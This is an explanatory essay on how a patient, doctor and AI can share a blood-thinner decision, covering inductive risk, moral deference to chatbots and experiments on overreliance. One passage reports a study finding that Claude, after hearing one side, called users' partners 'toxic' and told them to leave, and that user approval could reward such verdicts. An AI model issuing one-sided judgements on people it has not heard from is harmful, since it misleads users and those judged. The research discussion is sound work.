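Two patients with the same forecasts can be right to make different choices about the drug. One who thinks a bleed is half as bad as a stroke should take it, because the expected harm, counted in strokes, is 3.5 with the drug and 5.5 without it. One who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke should refuse it, because the expected harm is then 8 with the drug and 7 without it.

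The AI can provide the four percentages, which are the risks of a stroke and of a bleed with and without the drug, and its record with earlier patients is evidence of how far to trust them. However accurate these percentages are, they don't determine w, which is how bad the patient considers a bleed compared with a stroke. An AI that recommends the drug has in effect assumed that w is below 1.5, even if its answer never mentions the trade-off. Few patients could put a number on w, but many could say whether they would accept two extra bleeds among 100 people to prevent three strokes.

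The patient's values also determine which factual errors matter. If the AI overlooked a second bleed, and the true risk of bleeding with the drug is 5%, the drug is better only when w is below 0.75. That changes the right choice for a patient whose w is 1, but not for one whose w is 0.5 or 2. A patient who knows their w even roughly can therefore tell whether a doubtful forecast is worth checking.

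The formula leaves out a lot, including how much strokes vary in severity and the drug's drawbacks besides bleeding. If taking a tablet every day bothers the patient as much as one extra percentage point of stroke risk, the threshold for w falls from 1.5 to 1. A patient's w may also rest on a factual mistake, such as believing that every stroke leaves people unable to speak. An AI can correct that belief, and the patient may then revise w.

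### Where values enter the interpretation

The argument from inductive risk, a long-running argument in the philosophy of science, casts doubt on the division the example suggests, in which the AI provides the facts and the patient provides the values. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when it is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement. For example, people should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

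It applies to the patient's old bleed. Suppose the AI's evidence makes it 90% likely that the cause has gone. If wrongly saying "gone" is k times as bad as wrongly saying "still there", then "gone" is the better answer only when its probability is above k/(k + 1). With k at 4, the threshold is 80% and the AI should say that the cause has gone. With k at 19, the threshold is 95% and it should say that the cause is still there. The patient would see only a statement of medical fact, with no sign that it depended on k.

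In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier steps in research, such as choosing a method and classifying the evidence. An AI system faces similar choices when it decides which studies to include, how severe a bleed must be to count as major, and when to stop searching the record. Douglas later argued that values can properly affect how much evidence someone demands, but shouldn't count as evidence themselves. A patient who dreads another bleed has good reason to want strong evidence that the cause has gone, but the dread isn't evidence that the cause remains.

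The standard reply is that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide whether to accept a hypothesis. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) gives the example of a polio vaccine that may contain live virus. How serious a mistake about its safety would be depends on whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, and the hypothesis that it is safe leaves this open. A scientist who reports the probability lets each user judge how much an error would matter in their own case. Audi examines an exchange between Rudner and the philosopher Isaac Levi, who similarly separated accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. For example, a patient can believe that the cause of an illness has gone and still act as though it might remain.

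Rudner anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which itself requires a value judgement. One answer is that being 90% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. Even if Rudner is right, the exact percentage usually affects the decision much less than a verdict does. Suppose the drug adds two percentage points to the risk of a bleed if the old cause has gone, and six points if it hasn't. If the AI gives only the verdict "gone", the patient should take the drug when w is below 1.5. If it gives a 90% probability that the cause has gone, the average added risk is 2.4 points and the threshold falls to 1.25. A patient whose w is 1.4 would then take the drug based on the verdict but refuse it based on the probability. Changing the probability from 90% to 88%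 would only lower the threshold from 1.25 to about 1.21.

Reporting a probability therefore removes much of the problem in the final verdict, but not the choices Douglas identified, because a 3% risk of a major bleed means little to a patient who doesn't know what counts as major. Reporting a probability also helps only if the percentage is about right, and language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions.

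### Taking moral conclusions on another's word

Some people will want the AI to supply the values too. For example, a woman who must decide about the drug for her father because he has dementia might ask a chatbot what she ought to do, and accept the answer.

People often accept factual claims from better-informed sources. For AI systems that outperform human experts, *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people treat the AI's output as part of their total evidence, which is more cautious than letting it replace their own reasons. Deferring on moral questions seems stranger. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) point out that it would be odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so.

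The philosopher Alison Hills has given one of the best-known arguments against moral deference. In outline, it runs:

1. Acting well means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. This takes moral understanding, which includes being able to explain those reasons and apply them to similar cases.
3. Accepting a conclusion on somebody's word can tell a person what is right, but it doesn't give them this understanding.
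4. People who can work out a moral question for themselves therefore have a strong reason not to defer.

Paulina Sliwa disputes the importance of understanding. People often ask friends for advice about hard moral decisions because they care about acting well. On her view, knowing what is right can be enough, and a friend can pass that knowledge on. When deference does seem wrong, there is usually another explanation. For example, the person should already have known the answer or had no reason to trust the adviser.

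David Enoch accepts that something may be lost by deferring to another's moral judgement, but argues that deferring can still be right. A person who is unsure what is right may wrong somebody else, and should take the course that makes this less likely. If an adviser's moral judgement is better than the daughter's and she follows her own instead, she would be putting her father at risk for the sake of her own understanding.

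Enoch's argument is convincing when people can identify a better adviser. That is difficult with a chatbot, because no later event will show the daughter which of its moral conclusions were right. The argument is also weaker when the patient decides for himself, since he bears most of the risk and others are unlikely to know better what matters to him.

The daughter could also use the chatbot's reasons without taking its word. If it says that her father always hated depending on other people, she can judge for herself whether that is true and how much it matters. Landes and colleagues favour this approach because it works even with an untrustworthy adviser. But it protects her less well when the chatbot leaves reasons out.

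### Consistency

Calibrated trust is hard to define for choices that depend on values, because reliability normally means how often a system gets the right answer. Where there is no agreed answer, the main alternatives are to judge advice by its consistency, its fit with the person's considered values, the quality of its reasons, and whether anyone is accountable for it.

Consistency is the easiest to test. If an AI recommends the drug in seven of ten runs with the same facts and stated values, it can be right in at most seven, whichever answer is right. Inconsistency therefore limits how reliable the AI can be, even when nobody knows the right answer.

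ChatGPT failed this test soon after its release. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in December 2022, using several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. The researchers then showed each participant one of six answers, three for and three against, with one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

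The advice influenced people's judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Its effect was about the same whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. Yet the judgements they said they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read, so many seem to have adopted it without noticing.

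The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, so the result may not hold for less attentive readers. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, though some decisions didn't change.

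The models have changed since then, which can itself make advice inconsistent. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's moral advice became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning it was more likely to allow harm to some people for a better total outcome. A user who asks the same question after an update might get a different answer.

An AI system can give consistent answers that are wrong. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist's verdicts on sample cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so it could only approximate what its own trainer would say, and making it more consistent would only have improved that approximation.

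### Fit with the person's values

A good recommendation should change when the patient's values do. The patient can test this by asking the AI twice, saying first that a bleed would be half as bad as a stroke and then that it would be twice as bad. With the forecasts in the example, the recommendation should switch. An AI that recommends the drug both times is not taking the patient's values into account.

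AI systems may not match what most people think, and matching it would not be enough anyway. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two ChatGPT models' predictions with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. A model can rank actions in much the same order as people do but still predict inaccurately how wrong people think each one is.

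Some philosophers have proposed AI assistants that take the user's moral principles and recommend how to follow them. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) objects that the user's principles might be unacceptable, and that an assistant that simply applies them leaves the user out of the moral reasoning. The first objection matters more when the choice affects other people. The second would also apply to the patient if the AI took a number for w and returned only a verdict, because people often learn what they care about by thinking through a choice.

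An AI can also match a person's decision without sharing their reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested whether people prefer an AI that matches their decision or one that shares their reasons. Its 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. For each dilemma, they saw replies from three AI advisers and chose the one they would want to ask. The example in the table is a participant who values caring for others more than achievement.

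| Adviser | Example reply | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reasons only | Stay at home, because a lasting friendship doesn't require overextending yourself | 40% |
| Matches the decision and the reasons | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Matches the decision only | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |

The most popular adviser argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite choice. People may want advice that shows them an option they hadn't considered, as long as it starts from something they care about. However, the researchers inferred each participant's "decision" from the questionnaire and never asked what the person would do, so some participants may have preferred that adviser because they agreed with its recommendation.

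The preference didn't carry over to other tasks, where participants had no clear favourite among the same advisers. They also became less willing to use any of them as the AI's role grew, turning down all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about drafting a message and 38% about letting an AI act for them. The consulting and acting tasks involved the same situations, so their rates can be compared fairly, but the drafting tasks involved different ones. People whose values pointed more strongly one way were more likely to refuse advice and drafts.

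### The quality of the reasons

A person who can't check a moral conclusion can still examine the argument for it. In several experiments, people thought AI advice was at least as good as advice from humans, including professionals:

- Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, had 404 people each compare ChatGPT's answer to a reader's question with a columnist's. They rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced, complete and empathetic.
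- Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 US adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without saying which was which. They rated GPT-4's more highly.
- Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and preferred GPT-4o's on almost every measure except nuance.

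These ratings measure what readers like, which is weak evidence of moral quality. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the model's advantage to its style. The humans whom the model outscored in the Aharoni experiment were also undergraduates, so the result is little evidence of expertise.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) partly addressed this problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. Their 187 raters included MBA students, members of the public, and academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. When raters had to choose without knowing the source, they preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few experts to rule out chance.

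In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues tested whether seeing the advice made people more willing to accept it from an AI:

| What participants saw | What the researchers asked | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Would you rather get advice from a human expert or an AI? | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | Which advice is more useful? | 53.2% |
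| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | Which advice is more useful? | 46.3% |

The researchers conclude that people distrust AI advice less once they see how good it is. That may be so, but the people who had seen the advice were also asked a different question. Someone can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person about their own dilemma.

Landes and colleagues tested whether good reasons persuade people. In their first experiment, 189 people read advice from GPT-4o on everyday dilemmas. The advice swayed them about equally whether it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a doctorate, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

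In their second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI for advice on problems of their choice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless answers. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. The people who got useless answers gave the AI's advice very low ratings. Everyone then saw plausible moral advice that the researchers had prepared, arguing for either the selfish or the unselfish option. This advice influenced both groups about equally.

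The third experiment varied the reasons an AI gave for its recommendation. Its 663 participants judged a dilemma, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, as promised, or to somebody online for $300. The AI then recommended the selfish option. Some participants saw plausible reasons for it, some only a neutral summary of the dilemma, and some absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. On a 100-point scale, the recommendation with only a summary moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. With plausible reasons, the shift was about 10 points, judging from the reported averages, which was not significantly larger. Absurd reasons moved people 7 points away from the selfish option.

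Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice if it seems good enough and has no obvious faults. Another possible explanation for the middle group is that participants supplied the main reason for the selfish option themselves, since the summary mentioned the higher price. The experiment still gives little support to the idea that people weigh an AI's moral arguments carefully. Readers who reject only absurd reasons won't notice that a fluent argument for the blood thinner has left out the patient's fear of bleeding.

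### Accountability

A doctor who gives bad advice may have to justify it to the patient, to colleagues or in court. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that doctors also have power over what their patients believe and which treatments they can get. Medicine responds by training doctors in ethics and treating patient autonomy as a central principle.

Chatbots have no equivalent responsibility of their own. Krügel and colleagues argue that they shouldn't give moral advice because they are not moral agents, though the researchers doubt that a chatbot would recognise every question with a moral side. Making the company accountable would help with the forecasts, since a court could establish that a chatbot gave the wrong risk of stroke. Holding the company accountable for the wrong w seems harder, unless the chatbot ignored what the patient had said. The daughter also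 remains accountable to her family for the decision about her father, and she would need to give them a better reason than the chatbot's recommendation.

### Value judgements in everyday conversations

Experiments can show that AI advice influences moral judgements, but not how often people ask for it. Sharma and colleagues, of Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, looked for evidence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They had AI models rate the conversations so they didn't have to read them.

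One of the researchers' measures was "value judgment distortion potential", which occurs when users hand moral judgements over to the AI. A conversation counts as moderate if, for example, the user regularly asks the AI to decide whether they are a good person, and as severe if they say they trust only its ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe. At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, the figure the researchers use for illustration, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily.

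The researchers also measured the potential for false beliefs and for actions that don't reflect the user's values, such as sending a message that the AI wrote. At least one of the three kinds of potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development. Overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for programming.

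In the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe value judgement potential, users nearly always asked Claude for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?" The judgements were most often about other people in their lives. After hearing only one side, Claude labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told some users to leave them. Users rarely objected.

These figures measure a risk of harm, and the researchers stress that deferring to somebody isn't harmful in itself. A user who asks whether they were wrong to shout at a friend may treat Claude's answer as one opinion among several. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so the AI could have rated a moderate case as mild or severe.

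The researchers found no conversations in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. They could detect this only if the user regretted it and said so in the same conversation. Krügel's participants mostly believed that they would have reached the same judgement without advice, so people like them would have had no regret to report. Regret was easier to find when users had acted on the AI's words. Some sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and later told it, "it wasn't me".

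People also seem to like being given verdicts. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Developers who train a model on such ratings could make it more willing to judge. The participants who preferred an AI adviser with an opposing recommendation were reading about somebody else's dilemma. They may have found it easier to welcome disagreement than a person asking whether their own partner is in the wrong.

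## Ways of dividing a decision between people and AI

An AI system can recommend an answer before a person has thought about the case, or wait until the person has answered. It can also supply evidence for and against the person's own ideas, or help with each step without giving a conclusion. Researchers have tested all of these arrangements, and none has worked best every time.

### Who answers first

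In the most common arrangement, the AI presents its recommendation, often with an explanation, and the person accepts, rejects or edits it. This is simple, but it encourages people to work backwards from the answer instead of starting with the facts. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) report that when they and their colleagues tested this arrangement, overreliance grew with repeated use, even in short sessions. It was also much worse on difficult decisions, because people who were unsure of their own answer had little basis for questioning the AI's.

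An alternative is for the person to answer first, then see the AI's answer and decide whether to change their own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of it in an experiment with 199 people. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some answered before they saw a simulated AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Other groups got the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

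Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with immediate explanations but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who like effortful thinking benefited more than others, so the measures did least for those who were probably least inclined to check.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found instead that answering before seeing the AI's prediction significantly increased overreliance on the AI when it was wrong, whether or not it explained its predictions. They analysed results from 298 people, who imagined that they worked in a university's student support office. Participants used grades, exam records and family background to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the students. About half of the participants saw its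 prediction immediately, and the rest answered first.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's view of it. The tasks may also explain why the two experiments had different results. In the meal experiment, participants could compare the AI's list of ingredients with the picture. In the student experiment, the researchers chose the AI's mistakes at random, so rereading a student's file would rarely have revealed one. Answering first may therefore help mainly when the evidence can show that the AI is wrong, though neither experiment tested this. The case of the patient's old bleed is closer to the student experiment than to the meal experiment.

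*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors, who diagnosed written cases based on real patients. One group could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other answered first, using their normal resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. It gave its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed.

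Doctors who saw the AI's output before answering averaged 85%, and those who answered first averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who saw the output first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment.

In the answer-first version, the researchers told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggest that those answers influenced it anyway. Chatbot users could easily run into the same problem. A doctor who wants a second opinion on the old bleed would do better to give the AI only the record, then compare its answer with their own.

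### Help that changes with the user's trust

Measures that reduce overreliance can increase underreliance, so it may be better to use them only when someone is likely to trust the AI too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (*Adjust for Trust*, 2026) tested this approach with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

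The doctors' trust in the AI greatly affected what they did when they disagreed with it. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer if trust fell below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong if trust rose above 8. At low trust, the supporting reasons cut the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and how well calibrated the AI's confidence was. At high trust, the opposing reasons cut it by 19% to 36%. Accuracy also improved in both cases, by up to 20%. A forced ten-second pause reduced overreliance at high trust, but a message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help at low trust.

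Giving the same explanations every time worked less well, and always giving supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople, and most of the experiments used a simulated AI. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which rarely happens with judgement-level tasks.

The system depended on people reporting their trust, because the researchers couldn't infer it accurately from behaviour. Chatbot users could apply the same idea themselves. For example, a patient could ask for the best reasons against a recommendation before accepting it, or the best reasons for it before dismissing it. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would do this at the right moments.

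### Evidence for and against the person's own ideas

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different arrangement, which he calls evaluative AI. It works in four steps:

1. The AI helps to rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones.
2. The person chooses a hypothesis to examine.
3. The AI gives the evidence for and against it, if useful in comparison with a rival hypothesis.
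4. The person examines other hypotheses in the same way, then decides.

The AI need not recommend anything. For the old bleed, the doctor might ask it to assess the hypothesis that the cause has gone.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version around the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a finding counts for or against a hypothesis. In its standard form,

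weight of evidence = log (chance of the finding if the hypothesis is true / chance of the finding if it is false).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follow-up scan is clear in 80% of patients whose cause has gone and 20% of those whose cause remains. A clear scan is then four times as likely if the hypothesis is true, so its weight is positive. Suppose also that 5% of the first group and 25% of the second have another minor bleed. That finding is a fifth as likely if the hypothesis is true, so its weight is negative. If the two findings are independent within each group, their weights add up to log (4 × 1/5) = log 0.8, so together they count slightly against the hypothesis.

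The patient and doctor can look up both findings in the record. But if the AI missed the second bleed, the evidence would seem to favour the hypothesis by four to one.

Le and colleagues found that this design led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than either recommendations or explanations alone, though it caused slightly more underreliance than recommendations did. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants made little use of the evidence, whereas Le and colleagues' participants engaged with it. Listing evidence probably helps only people who read it, and the design can't ensure that they do.

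### Help with each step, without a conclusion

*A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) argues for "pre-conclusive" tools, which help with parts of the reasoning but leave the conclusion to the person. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) tests an assistant that does this for the search stage. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time and took notes. The assistant summarised the notes on request and asked participants what they still needed to know. With this help, they chose more accurately and felt more confident, especially when they couldn't predict how useful the next fact would be.

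Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared help of this kind with recommendations in a more realistic setting. They asked 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator to choose a diversion airport in three situations: an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of the destination airport. There were eight pilots in each of four groups:

- **No AI.** During the emergency, pilots saw a table of nearby airports with details such as weather, runways and fuel.
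- **Recommendations.** The system also suggested up to three airports once the emergency began.
- **Continuous support.** Coloured highlights marked possible problems at each airport, both before and during the emergency, but the system recommended nothing.
- **Both.** Pilots had the highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

The airport closure was the test of overreliance. With Hamburg closed, the system ranked Hanover first. This looked sensible, but the system didn't take traffic into account, and many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover.

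| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the recommendations group overlooked the traffic significantly more often than the group without AI (one-tailed p = 0.02). Zhang and Reicherts (2025) conclude that continuous support led to less overreliance than recommendations did. That may be true, but the comparison is between four pilots and six, and a standard two-tailed exact test gives p ≈ 0.6.

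Half the pilots with continuous support still missed the traffic problem. The highlights may have contributed, because they marked the slightly wet runway at Berlin in red. Pilots knew the runway was safe, but some found the colour hard to ignore and looked more favourably on Hanover.

Recommendations did not lead to faster decisions than continuous support, contrary to what the researchers had expected. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073). Many pilots with both had already made a plan during normal flight and used the recommendation to confirm it, while those with only the recommendation had to check it from scratch. Decision times were similar in all four groups after the airport closed, when there was no time pressure.

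Zhang and Reicherts also describe an experiment in which people used language models to help choose investment funds for a given investor. One AI recommended funds, while the other asked for the person's plan and commented on it. People who got comments built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades. But participants found the recommendations a better source of new ideas, and about equal numbers preferred each AI. A patient who has no plan yet may get little help from an assistant that can only comment on plans.

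### Does adding a person improve the result?

All these arrangements keep a person involved, which helps accuracy only if the person adds something. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, measured as Hedges' g (Cohen's d corrected for small samples). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

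| Experiments included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks, with open-ended answers | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
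| Sub-tasks divided in advance | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks include routine parts that can be left to AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

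How well people and AI work together depends partly on which of them is better at the task. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and people were 55% accurate. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with its help. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

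The comparison is demanding. A patient usually doesn't know in advance whether the doctor or the AI is better at interpreting old bleeds, so they can't simply choose the better one. Picking the higher of two measured scores also slightly overstates the better performer's ability, because some of its lead may be luck.

Most of those experiments predate current chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the research. Its run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and the pattern is much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. AI did much better than people on decision tasks and about as well on creation tasks. The earlier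 difference between the two kinds of task may therefore partly reflect whether people or AI were better at them.

Results were better when people and AI handled different sub-tasks. This is only weak support for dividing a decision by step, because the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' decisions.

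### Doctors with GPT-4

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues that found a similar gap in medicine. In the trial, 50 doctors worked on up to six written cases using their usual resources, either with or without a language model. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

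The later trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring method, but this time AI helped the doctors. They scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on the group. The doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answers may have improved partly because they had a second chance to think, since the 75% was their own initial score.

Doctors may have done better in the later trial because the researchers had set up the AI to compare and criticise diagnoses, or because they showed every participant how to paste in the whole case. Lack of skill in using the model was one suggested reason for the poor result in 2024. The trial can't separate these two explanations. The AI alone still had the highest score (90% in the paper's summary, 87% in its results), though it wasn't significantly ahead of the doctors who used it. The better workflow narrowed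 the gap, but there is no sign that adding a doctor improved on the AI.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a more recent study, came closer to real consultations by testing an AI that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. It reports a sign of overreliance and notes that AI may help more when doctors receive training or use a workflow designed for collaboration.

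The written cases probably understate what doctors contribute, because somebody had already taken the history, examined the patient and ordered the tests before the AI saw anything. In the blood-thinner decision, that work includes finding out whether there was a second bleed and asking the patient what they fear most.

### The blood-thinner decision, step by step

No experiment has tested a complete division of work for a decision like this one, so the table combines evidence from different tasks with some judgement. Sampling means checking a few outputs of the same kind and looking at the rest only if those contain errors. An independent check uses a source that had no access to the AI's answer.

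| Step | What to do | How | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: entries the AI found | Check independently if the decision depends on them, and sample the rest | Open the original record for the date of the old bleed and the current medicines | Citation and quotation errors found by Onweller and colleagues and by the EBU and BBC, though not in medical records |
| Retrieval: entries the AI missed | Check independently | Search the record for other bleeds, and ask the patient | Zhang and colleagues found that pilots often overlooked what the system left out; the remedy is a judgement |
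| Computation: the arithmetic | Sample | Confirm the inputs, then try a second calculator | Judgement |
| Computation: the risk forecast | Accept as an estimate, if it comes from a formula tested on similar patients | Change it only for a specific fact that the formula leaves out | Grove and colleagues found that formulas usually matched or beat experts; the exception is a judgement |
| Interpretation: the old bleed | Check independently | The doctor forms a view, then asks the AI for evidence for and against without revealing that view; a specialist decides if the answer could change the choice | Mixed: Le and colleagues and Buçinca and colleagues support parts of this, while *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* and Spillner and colleagues do not; using a specialist is a judgement |
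| Choice: how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke | Keep for the person | The patient decides, with the risks stated as numbers of people out of 100 | Judgement, because the answer depends on the patient's values |
| Choice: what follows from that comparison | Sample | Ask the AI again with the opposite priorities and see whether its recommendation changes | Judgement |
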